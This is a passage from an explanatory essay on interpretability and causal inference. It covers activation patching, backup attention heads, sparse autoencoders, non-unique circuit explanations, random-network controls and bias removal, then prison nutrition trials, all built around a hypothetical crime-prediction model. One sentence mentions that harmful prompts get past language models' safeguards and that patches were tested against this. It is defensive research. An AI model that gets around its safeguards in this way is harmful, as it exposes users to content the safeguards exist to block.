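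*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two directions, which works for both of these rules. It would not work for a rule that gives a high score when at least two of three units are on. If all three are on, switching one off leaves two, so the score stays high. If all three are off, switching one on isn't enough to raise the score. The analyst would have to change two units together to detect the effect of any of them.

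Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of these failures. For a component A, they define an interaction, which in the diet example is

score(bad) − score(good, A from bad) − score(bad, A from good) + score(good).

Under the OR rule, the interaction is 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −0.20. Adding A to the good-diet run raises the score by 0.20, which they call A's pure effect. They prove that noising measures the sum of the pure effect and the interaction, which is zero under this rule. Under the AND rule, the pure effect is zero and the interaction is +0.20. The interaction is zero in the three-unit network above because the units' contributions add up.

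They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. Some of these heads copy the right name to the output, and others can do so if the first group fails.

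The head with the largest pure effect added 2.575 logits to the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Its interaction with the rest of the network was −2.281, so removing it lowered the preference by only 0.294 logits, which ranked it 12th by removal. Four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by removal.

Removing more components can do less damage. Removing the 26 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the 26 were working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the 26 were removed. Testing either group alone would not have revealed this.

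Duplicates sometimes hide only part of a component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backups made up for about 70% of what was lost. But checking every combination of components is impossible. Even in GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, the attention heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets.

Comparing very similar inputs reduces the interactions. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in a sentence, the rankings by removal and by pure effect had a correlation of 0.919. When they used a sentence with three different names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2. They also found that the rankings differed in newer model families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

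This is a reason to compare two people who differ only in diet, but similar inputs can also hide part of the mechanism. When the names were swapped, ranking heads by the effect of removing them missed all four heads of one group in the known circuit, including one that ranked second when three different names were used. These heads help to detect that a name occurs twice, which is still true after the swap. In the crime model, comparing two people who differ only in diet would not reveal a unit that detects whether somebody is young, even if diet affected only young people's scores.

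### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

Testing every unit is less useful if each unit mixes several features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few components from a long list. Researchers hope each component will correspond to something a person can recognise.

A layer can represent more features than it has units, as long as only a few are active at once. Suppose two units represent bad diet by the direction (1, 0), bad sleep by (−0.5, 0.87) and low income by (−0.5, −0.87). If someone sleeps badly but has neither of the other problems, the units might hold (−1, 1.74), twice the sleep direction. Neither number means much on its own, but together they indicate bad sleep.

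For an activation vector **x**, a typical sparse autoencoder calculates strengths *z*₁, *z*₂, … that cannot be negative, multiplies each by its direction, and adds the results to produce a reconstruction **x̂**. Training adjusts both the directions and the way the strengths depend on **x** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers name each component by looking at the records or texts that activate it most strongly and deciding what those have in common. They can then patch or remove the component as they would a single unit.

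The preference for few active components rests on an assumption that can be wrong. In the example above, an activation of (1, 0) could come from someone whose only problem is a bad diet, with a strength of 1. It could also come from someone with a bad diet at strength 2 and bad sleep and low income each at strength 1, because the last two together cancel half of the first. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the autoencoder would attribute the activation to diet alone. That explanation would be false if the person was also poor and sleeping badly.

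### A simple model as an abstraction of the network

Once researchers have found the relevant components, they need to explain what those components calculate together. One approach is to write a simple causal model and test whether the network implements it. The model is an abstraction of the network if each variable in the model corresponds to a group of activations in the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing those activations.

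Suppose the proposed model first decides whether a person is unhealthy, meaning that they eat badly or sleep badly, and then flags unhealthy people under 25. The analyst thinks a group of units in the network represents "unhealthy". The proposed model flags neither a 22-year-old who eats and sleeps well nor a 60-year-old who eats badly. But if the analyst copies the value of "unhealthy" from the older person to the younger one, it flags the younger person. The analyst can then copy the activations of those units in the same way and check whether the network also flags the younger person.

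Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. This is a stronger test than predicting ordinary outputs, because the simple model can predict those correctly even if the network computes them differently.

Several explanations can still pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

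They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network that still gave the right answer for every input with the rest deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also produced more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for calculating XOR and searched for units that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to units with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

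As the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to calculate up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare units, but did not remove the problem.

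These totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. In one network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed. One combines "at least one input is on" with "not both are on". Another negates "both are on or neither is". These two formulas use the same two units and differ only in whether a unit's value stands for a statement or its opposite, so many readers would treat them as the same explanation. But there was also a real difference about which part of the network does what, because either of two units could represent "at least one input is on".

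Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not narrow the candidates to one. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, the only part they could search.

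### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many it ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks can produce similar errors.

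*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses networks with random parameters as a test case. These networks have learned nothing about the task, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in one has produced a false positive. The paper cites research in which attribution maps still looked plausible after the network was randomised, and sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers. Causal methods can also produce false positives. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to calculate a logic gate.

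The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and compare the results. If *B* is the number of copies, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose an analyst can predict people's diets from the crime model's activations with 80% accuracy, and seven of 100 randomised copies do at least as well. Then *p* = 8/101, or about 0.08, which is weak evidence that training produced the result. The smallest possible value with 100 copies is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% level, but only if the crime model outperforms all of them.

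*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to the language model BERT using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes did significantly better on BERT than on the randomised versions only at the middle layers.

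Probes can do well on random layers because the input words contain much of the answer, and some of that information survives a random calculation. A probe's success may therefore show only that the information was in the input. In a third test, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a different language model, Pythia-160M, for the places' names. They did fairly well on the model's initial representation of the words, with an *R*² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after random layers but rose slightly after trained ones. Probes clearly did better on the last trained layers than on the random ones, which suggests that training had added some geographic structure.

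A random control cannot settle every question about a decision. If a randomly initialised crime model gave different scores for two diets, diet would be a cause of its decisions, and patching could correctly find the units that carried the effect. But it would be wrong to describe those units as something the model had learned about diet. The best control depends on the claim. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether one layer adds anything can randomise only that layer.

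The same work recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of choosing one. It considers the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics, and replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical.

### Stricter tests and equivalent interpretations

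Requiring explanations to meet stricter criteria can reduce their number, as the earlier OR network shows. A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test, because either A or B is enough to give a high score to somebody who eats badly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

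*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that extra interventions can resolve a case like this. If the analyst switches on A for a person who eats well, the score rises to 0.30. The explanation that contains only B predicts no change, so it fails. Switching on B rules out the explanation that contains only A, which leaves only the circuit with both units. This works because the analyst knows that A and B exist and are interchangeable. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate the explanations may be as hard as finding the mechanism.

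Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes. They discuss proposals to test each explanation against several criteria. An explanation that meets all of them would deserve more confidence, even if nobody could prove it was the only one.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This would allow an analyst to discover that two networks work the same way without first describing how either works.

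To estimate whether two networks share an interpretation, the method creates a variant of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, giving a score near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

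Sun and Toneva tested the method on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They produced 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01.

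They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models of up to almost three billion parameters on the sentences about John and Mary. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits for the task. If the result holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one.

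The method does not fully avoid the problem Méloux and colleagues identified. To create a variant of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were outside its circuit. If several circuits pass the usual tests, a component outside one circuit may be essential to another. Their results are strongest for the hand-written algorithms, where they knew the right answer in advance.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

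Another response is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and change what a network does. Two engineers might disagree about which of several circuits in the crime model is the real one, but if each engineer's circuit correctly predicts the effect of removing diet, either may be good enough for a repair. Méloux and colleagues accept this as reasonable, provided researchers state what they want the explanation for.

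*Sparse Feature Circuits* tested such a repair, called SHIFT, on the task of telling professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier can learn gender instead of profession. A classifier that used only gender would be right about everyone in the training data. In a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it would be right about only half the people, because it would misclassify every male nurse and every female professor.

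The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that most affect the classifier. A person then looks at the text that activates each one. Some features responded to medical or academic terms, and others detected the word "he" or women's names. The person marks the features that should not affect the classification, and the method switches them off.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) scores this kind of removal by how far it raises a classifier's accuracy on balanced data toward that of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. If the removal raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, and the directly trained classifier reached 90%, the score would be 25/30, or 83%.

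*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for a narrower range of text. It reports that accuracy rose by 12.5% for the group that the classifier handled worst, and that the classifier's output matched gender less closely. But this version chose the features by measuring their effect on gender predictions in balanced data, rather than by a person's judgement, so it needed examples that the original training set did not contain.

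*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) carried out the same task on three language models. Its method identified professions about as accurately as SHIFT, and sometimes slightly more accurately. A measure of the remaining gender information stayed close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. These results are good evidence that a repair can work without a complete explanation of the network, at least when the unwanted feature is as easy to recognise as gender.

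Removal is riskier when one component combines wanted and unwanted information. *FIND* (2020), an earlier system that let people disable features in a text classifier, reduced gender bias in a profession task without a severe loss of accuracy. But on two collections of abusive messages, disabling features on the advice of online participants made gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about gender, so people had to decide whether to keep partly useful features. Disabling every feature that involved gender words reduced the bias on most measures but removed 18 of the 30 features on average.

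A repair can also have side effects that general tests miss. *PatchBench* (2026) used activation patching to stop language models from responding to harmful prompts that had got past their safeguards. The patches often worked on similar harmful prompts, but they could spoil responses to harmless prompts with similar wording, even when scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed. After removing a feature from the crime model, the force would therefore have to check the scores of people with similar records as well as the overall accuracy.

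SHIFT also requires someone to know which features to remove. In the biographies, "he" is clearly irrelevant to whether a person is a nurse. A reviewer of the crime model could safely remove a feature that responded only to recordings from custody cells. A feature that responded to sleeping on the back would be harder to judge. Removing it would repair the model if the link between sleep position and crime were an artefact of the records, but otherwise might discard a real cause of crime.

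## Testing whether a feature really causes the outcome

Suppose an analyst has concluded from paired tests and activation patching that the crime model uses diet and sleep position. To find out whether either also causes crime, the analyst needs evidence about people, preferably from cases where something changed their diet or sleep position. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

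| Test | What a positive result excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New people from the same source | Coincidence | Common causes, and quirks in how the source collects records |
| Another place and time | Quirks of the original records | Common causes that exist in both places |
| An outcome the feature cannot influence | Common causes that would affect both outcomes | Common causes that affect only the real outcome |
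| Adjustment for common causes | The common causes in the records | Missing or badly measured ones |
| Stability across environments | Associations that shift with circumstances | Hidden common causes that act the same way everywhere |
| Natural experiment | Common causes, recorded or not, if the event struck at random | Other effects of the same event |
| Randomised trial | Common causes, and effects of the outcome on the feature | Chance, dropout, and whether the result holds elsewhere |

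The order assumes that researchers carry out each test equally well. A natural experiment that covers a whole city can be more informative than a trial with 50 people.

### New people and new places

New data from the same source can rule out little besides coincidence, so data from another district would better test the link between sleep position and crime. If cameras in custody cells created that link, it should disappear in a district where everyone wears the same tracker at home. But the link between skipping breakfast and re-arrest, which poverty caused in the invented town, would still appear in any other town where poor people skip breakfast more often.

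An analyst who discarded every feature that failed to predict the outcome in a new place would discard some real causes, because a cause may have an effect only under certain conditions. For example, a poor diet might affect behaviour only in people who lack a particular vitamin. Diet could then contribute to crime in one town but not in another where bakers add the vitamin to bread.

### An outcome that diet cannot influence

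Skipping breakfast this year cannot affect whether a court convicted a person's parent 20 years ago. If people who skip breakfast are more likely to have a parent with a conviction, something else must link the two. An outcome used this way is called a negative control. Political scientists and economists call a similar check a placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* quotes one definition of it as looking for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold.

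Suppose 40% of poor people in the breakfast town have a parent with a past conviction, compared with 15% of the others. Of the 2,800 people who skip breakfast, 720 (25.7%) would have such a parent, compared with 1,280 of the 7,200 who eat it (17.8%). The similar gap in re-arrests, 18.6% compared with 12.2%, may therefore also come from a common cause.

*Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to list the suspected common causes beforehand, and the direction each would push the result. A negative control works only if the same unrecorded causes affect both the real outcome and the control outcome. For example, losing a job last year might make somebody skip breakfast and commit a theft, but it cannot have affected their parents' convictions, so a control that uses those convictions would miss it.

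Finding a gap does not prove that skipping breakfast is harmless either, because skipping it could have a real effect on top of the effect of poverty. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* adds that measurement error, or the way people got into the records, can produce an association with the control even if no common cause exists. Two biases in opposite directions can also cancel each other out.

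### Adjusting for poverty

If the records include the common cause, an analyst can estimate what would happen if somebody set everyone's breakfast habits. The adjustment formula is

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*),

where the sum runs over the values of *z*, the common cause. The analyst finds the rate of re-arrest in each group, then averages the groups according to their share of the whole population.

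The plain frequency averages the same group rates with different weights. About 43% of the people who skip breakfast are poor, compared with 11% of those who eat it, so the first group has a higher re-arrest rate even though breakfast does nothing. The formula gives both groups the town's overall share, which is 20%:

P(re-arrest | do(skip)) = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.14

P(re-arrest | do(eat)) = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.14

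Re-arrest is 14% with or without breakfast, and the apparent effect of 6.3 percentage points disappears.

If the records omit poverty, the analyst cannot average over *z* and is left with the misleading 18.6% and 12.2%. If the records identify a random half of the poor, adjustment gives 16.9% for skipping breakfast and 13.1% for eating it, so about 60% of the false effect remains. The negative control can reveal that the adjustment is incomplete. Among people not marked as poor, 21.8% of those who skip breakfast would have a parent with a conviction, compared with 16.5% of those who eat it.

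*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives two conditions for a valid adjustment. The variables in *z* must block every route that links *x* to *y* through a cause of *x*, and none may be an effect of *x*. The second condition rules out adjusting for everything in the database. Suppose sleeping on the back causes poor sleep, poor sleep causes irritability, and irritability causes fights. An analyst who compared only equally irritable people would remove the effect they wanted to measure.

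One way to meet the first condition is to measure all the direct causes of *x*. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives this version of the formula. The direct causes of diet might include income, local shops, working hours, illness and childhood habits. The data cannot confirm that such a list is complete. The formula also requires data on people with every combination of *x* and *z*. If every poor person skipped breakfast, nobody could calculate the re-arrest rate of poor people who eat it.

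### Stability across environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method that doesn't require the analyst to know in advance which features are common causes. If somebody changes anything except the outcome itself, the relationship between the outcome and its direct causes should stay the same. The method looks for sets of features with this property:

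1. The analyst collects data from several environments, such as towns, years or experiments.
2. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, the analyst tests whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in every environment.
3. The analyst keeps the sets that pass and reports only the features that appear in all of them.

For linear models, step 2 means checking whether the regression coefficients and the size of the remaining errors are the same everywhere.

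Suppose a second town of 10,000 people has twice as many poor residents as the first. A charity serves breakfast to many of them, so only 30% of the poor skip breakfast, compared with 60% in the first town. In both towns, the police re-arrest 30% of the poor and 10% of the others.

| Set of features | Re-arrest rates in town 1 | Re-arrest rates in town 2 | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 18% | No |
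| Breakfast | 18.6% if skipped, 12.2% if eaten | 20.0% if skipped, 17.4% if eaten | No |
| Poverty | 30% of the poor, 10% of others | 30% of the poor, 10% of others | Yes |
| Breakfast and poverty | 30% of the poor, 10% of others, whatever they eat | 30% of the poor, 10% of others, whatever they eat | Yes |

Poverty is the only feature in both sets that pass, so the method returns poverty and leaves out breakfast. With data from the first town alone, all four sets would pass, including the empty one, so the method would return no features.

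Write *S*\* for the true set of direct causes and *Ŝ* for the reported set. Peters and colleagues prove that

P(*Ŝ* ⊆ *S*\*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *α* is the error rate of each test. The proof is short. The true set passes with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, and whenever it does, a feature that appears in every passing set must belong to it. At *α* = 0.05, the method therefore has at most a 5% chance of reporting any feature that isn't a direct cause. It may miss real causes, and it will miss most of them if the environments are too similar.

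This guarantee requires that the environments not differ in how the outcome itself comes about. Crime data could easily violate this assumption, because the label is an arrest. If the second town's police made more arrests for the same behaviour, even the set containing poverty would fail. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume linear relationships, normally distributed errors and no hidden common causes of the features and the outcome.

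Hidden causes can lead the method to report a false cause. Suppose neither dataset records poverty, and the second comes from a survey of the first town that deliberately included extra people who skip breakfast, with 7,200 who skip it and 2,800 who eat it. The overall re-arrest rate would be 16.8% in the survey and 14% in the town, so the empty set would fail. But in both datasets the rate would be 18.6% for those who skip breakfast and 12.2% for those who eat it, so the set containing breakfast would pass, and the method would report breakfast as a cause.

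An analyst with records from only one place can create environments by splitting the records by a variable that is not an effect of the outcome. For example, the analyst could use year of birth but not time spent in prison. The number of feature sets is a practical obstacle, since the 34 features in the Durham model HART form about 17 billion sets.

A neural network that reads X-rays or raw sleep recordings has no short list of features to search. Developers can instead train it with a penalty for depending on the input differently in different environments, but they lose the guarantee that the search provides. A large enough network can fit nearly all its training cases in every environment, which leaves the penalty almost no errors to act on, whichever features the network uses. Two hospitals may also share a practice that creates a misleading relationship, such as taking portable X-rays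 of the sickest patients, and that relationship would look stable across both.

### Accidents that change what people eat

Sometimes an event changes a feature for reasons unrelated to the people it affects. Suppose a fire destroys a warehouse that supplies cheap breakfasts to half the districts of a city. The share of people who skip breakfast rises from 28% to 58% in those districts and stays at 28% elsewhere. If the re-arrest rate rises by 1.5 percentage points in the affected districts and does not change elsewhere, the estimated effect of skipping breakfast is to raise a person's chance of re-arrest by 1.5 / 0.30 = 5 percentage points.

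Where the fire struck did not depend on poverty, so the comparison can work even if nobody recorded poverty. But the fire must have affected re-arrests only through breakfast. If people also lost their jobs at the warehouse because of the fire, the five points would include the effect of unemployment. The estimate applies only to people who stopped eating breakfast because of the fire, who may differ from those who never ate it.

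### Supplements in prisons

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* describes this as removing every arrow that points to the treatment in a diagram of causes. If a coin toss determines who gets breakfast, poverty cannot influence who gets it, nor can causes that nobody has thought of. The two groups may still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

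Researchers have run such trials on diet and misconduct in prisons. *Influence of supplementary vitamins, minerals and essential fatty acids* (Gesch, Hammond and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial in which 231 young men in an English prison received either supplements or placebos (dummy capsules) for an average of 142 days. The researchers counted the disciplinary offences the prison proved against each man. Those who received supplements committed 11.8 offences per 1,000 days, 26.3% fewer than the placebo group (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 44.3%).

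The paper also reports a larger reduction, 35.1%, but this compares men who took supplements for at least two weeks with their own earlier records. The offence rate of the corresponding placebo group fell by 6.7%, which could easily be chance. The men do not seem to have known which capsules they were taking, since 48 of the 97 who guessed were right.

Zaalberg and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of nutritional supplements on aggression, rule-breaking, and psychopathology*, repeated the experiment with 221 Dutch prisoners aged 18 to 25, over one to three months. Staff reported significantly fewer incidents in the supplement group. The p-value was 0.017, but this came from a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.034. The researchers found no significant improvement in aggressiveness or psychiatric symptoms and advised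 caution.

*A systematic review of the effect of dietary and nutritional interventions* (Poulter, Coe and colleagues, 2024) reports the Dutch effect as a ratio of 0.6, or 40% fewer incidents. It also notes that the Dutch capsules contained almost five times as much omega-3, a type of fatty acid, as the English ones, and half as much vitamin D. If both trials found a real effect, it is hard to say which ingredient produced it.

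Two American trials led by Schoenthaler used only vitamins and minerals. In one, rule violations fell by 83% in the supplement group and by 55% in the placebo group. In the other, a low dose reduced serious violations to 0.61 times the placebo rate, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.90. The ratio for a high dose was 1.48, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.23. If Poulter and colleagues also calculated this ratio by dividing the supplement rate by the placebo rate, prisoners on the high dose did worse than those on placebos, though this could be chance.

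In Singapore, Raine and colleagues found that prisoners who took omega-3 reported behaving less antisocially after three months, while officers' reports showed no difference between the groups (*p* = 0.36). The Dutch trial had found the reverse, with improvement in staff reports but not in the prisoners' own answers. A real effect could appear in only one measure, but trials that use many measures are also more likely to find a difference in at least one by chance.

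### Larger trials and smaller effects

Researchers at Oxford planned a trial of 1,000 prisoners to confirm the English result. The trial registry ISRCTN (2009) lists the trial's completion date as the end of 2012, and a 2016 note records that registry staff had found no publications. A short summary of the results appears on the website of Think Through Nutrition, a charity. In *3 Prisons Study*, Stein, Gesch and colleagues report that they recruited 856 prisoners and that the supplement group's offences fell by 12% overall and its serious offences by 17%, while the placebo group's rates did not change.

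The summary is dated 2009, before the trial could have finished, and gives no confidence intervals. It covers only the 771 prisoners who took at least 80% of their capsules. Leaving out the others weakens the protection randomisation provides, because prisoners who keep to a daily routine may differ from those who don't, and the capsules themselves may affect who keeps to one. The charity also has an interest in the result, since it states in *Aylesbury Study* that it commissioned the first English trial.

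The most direct comparison between a correlation and an intervention comes from Australia. In a study of 136 male prisoners, those with low omega-3 levels were more aggressive (University of Wollongong, 2016). A model trained on those men's blood tests could have used omega-3 to predict aggression. The researchers then ran a pilot trial to test whether raising omega-3 levels would help. In *The effect of dietary supplementation on aggressive behaviour*, Cortie, Byrne and colleagues (2020) reported that both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, and calculated that a full trial would need 600 participants.

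For the main trial in *The effect of omega-3 long chain polyunsaturated fatty acids on aggressive behavior*, Meyer, Byrne and colleagues (2025) enrolled 314 men who had low omega-3 levels and had shown at least some aggression, so any effect of the deficiency on behaviour should have had a chance to appear. After 16 weeks, the average aggression score had fallen from 0.580 to 0.222 in the omega-3 group and from 0.678 to 0.148 in the placebo group. The difference between these changes was not significant (*p* = 0.50), and none of the other measures differed either.

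Without a placebo group, the researchers would have seen aggression fall by 62% and might have credited the capsules. Meyer and colleagues attribute the improvement to personal contact with the prisoners. Selection probably also contributed, because the trial admitted only men whose score was above zero, and some of them would have been in an unusually bad month.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The trial had about half the planned number of participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, and most of the men started with low aggression scores. The conference website also marks the abstract as "Withdrawn Post Notification" without giving a reason.

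*How small changes to prison food drastically cut inmate violence*, an article in BBC Science Focus, states that five prison trials found remarkably similar reductions in violence of around 30%. The individual results do not fit this description well. The English and Dutch trials counted all kinds of misconduct, not just violence. In the Schoenthaler trial with the 83% fall, violent violations fell by 80% with supplements and 56% with placebos, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.44).

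### From prison rules to crime

Reviews that include people outside prisons suggest that omega-3 has a small average benefit. *Omega‐3 supplementation to reduce antisocial behavior* (Raine and Saven, 2026) combined 25 randomised trials with 2,889 participants and found an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.065 to 0.198. If the scores follow a normal distribution, there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who took omega-3 would behave better than one who did not.

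Most participants were children, with an average age of about 10, and only two trials took place in prisons. One of those was the first English trial, whose capsules contained many other nutrients and much less omega-3 than average. Raine led five of the 25 trials, but counting each laboratory once gave almost the same average effect. Older trials found larger effects, as did trials that analysed only the people who followed the treatment.

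*The Efficacy of Nutritional Interventions in Reducing Childhood/Youth Aggressive and Antisocial Behavior* reports that broad nutritional programmes had a large effect on offending, but this result comes from only two studies. It also reports that changing people's diets worked considerably better than giving them supplements. Some of the benefits for aggression and antisocial behaviour shrank when the reviewers left out weaker studies.

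Raine and Saven describe a programme in Mauritius that gave children better nutrition, among other things, between the ages of three and five. At 23, the participants showed less criminal behaviour than a comparison group, and the benefit was larger for those who had been malnourished. Raine and Saven think this suggests that the food was partly responsible but does not prove it, because the programme changed more than the children's diet.

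The trials make it plausible that better nutrition slightly reduces misconduct among some young prisoners. But they counted broken rules and aggressive behaviour in custody, and a man who fights less in prison may be just as likely to burgle a house after his release. The trials also tested capsules, while the crime model uses grocery purchases. A household might buy more fresh food because prices fell, a shop opened nearby or somebody learned to cook, and each of these changes could affect crime differently.

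Trials of supplements also don't provide any evidence about sleep position. Researchers could test its effect separately by giving some people a device that vibrates when they roll onto their back and others an identical device that vibrates at random. Trackers would show whether the device changed how people slept. Before paying for this trial, the force could check much more cheaply whether the association holds when everyone's readings come from the same equipment.

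### How many people a trial needs

A trial that used re-arrest as its outcome would have to be much larger. Suppose 14% of people are re-arrested without the treatment and researchers want to detect a fall to 12%. They choose the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that if the fall is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

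*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ = 0.14 and *p*₂ = 0.12. The result is about 4,400 people in each group, or nearly 9,000 in total.

The first English trial needed only 231 participants because it was designed to detect a larger effect on a more frequent outcome. Before the trial, participants committed about 16 offences per 1,000 days, or more than two per man over 142 days. Re-arrest is recorded only as yes or no for each person, and most people are not re-arrested.

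The number of people needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a fall from 14% to 13% would take about 18,300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as detecting a fall to 12%. The study would also need about that many if the treatment lowered re-arrest by two points but only half of the people assigned to it followed it, because the average difference between the groups would then be one point. Researchers testing breakfast would therefore do better to recruit only people who usually skip it.

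The Wellcome Trust awarded £1,404,852 for the Oxford trial, according to 360Giving's *Nutrition as a modifiable causal factor in antisocial behaviours*, or about £1,640 for each of the 856 prisoners recruited. At the same rate, a trial measuring re-arrest with 4,400 people in each group would cost over £14 million in 2005 prices. This estimate is rough because the Oxford researchers also planned blood and attention tests, which a simpler trial could omit.

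Researchers could test diet and sleep position together without doubling the number of people. They could assign each person at random to a diet and, separately, to a sleeping device. Half of the people on each diet would then have a working device, so the same 9,000 people could be used for both comparisons, as long as the effect of diet did not depend much on how people slept.

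## Discoveries drawn from black-box models

The police force could not afford a large trial of every pattern its model relies on. The model can help it choose which patterns to test, because training compares far more combinations of habits than a criminologist could. The force would still need to test a pattern before treating it as a discovery about crime.

### Finding a hypothesis and confirming it

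Scientists test their hypotheses with statistics and experiments but usually come up with them informally. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) propose a systematic procedure for generating hypotheses.

A criminologist looking for ideas might compare a burglar with a neighbour who has never broken the law. If each of 1,000 habits occurs in half the population, the two will differ in about 500 of them. If only one habit is related to burglary, almost every difference the criminologist notices will be irrelevant. Training a model on many people and testing it on held-out data reduces the risk of mistaking such chance differences for patterns.

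Ludwig and Mullainathan want a hypothesis to be new, testable and correlated with the outcome in new cases. They also want it to be understandable, because otherwise nobody can apply it elsewhere. A researcher who knows only that judges jail one set of defendants more often than another can infer nothing about the next defendant. The hypothesis that skin colour affects detention suggests further tests, such as checking whether police treat people differently at night, when skin colour is harder to see.

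A hypothesis can meet all these requirements and still be false, for example if a common cause produces the correlation. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept this and consider such hypotheses worth finding and refuting.

Even a perfect correlation does not show what explains what. Posner and colleagues repeat a standard example from philosophy, in which anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow, or the shadow from the height, but only the height explains the shadow.

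### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can learn about the world from a model they cannot understand. In her view, the limit on what they can learn is link uncertainty, a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

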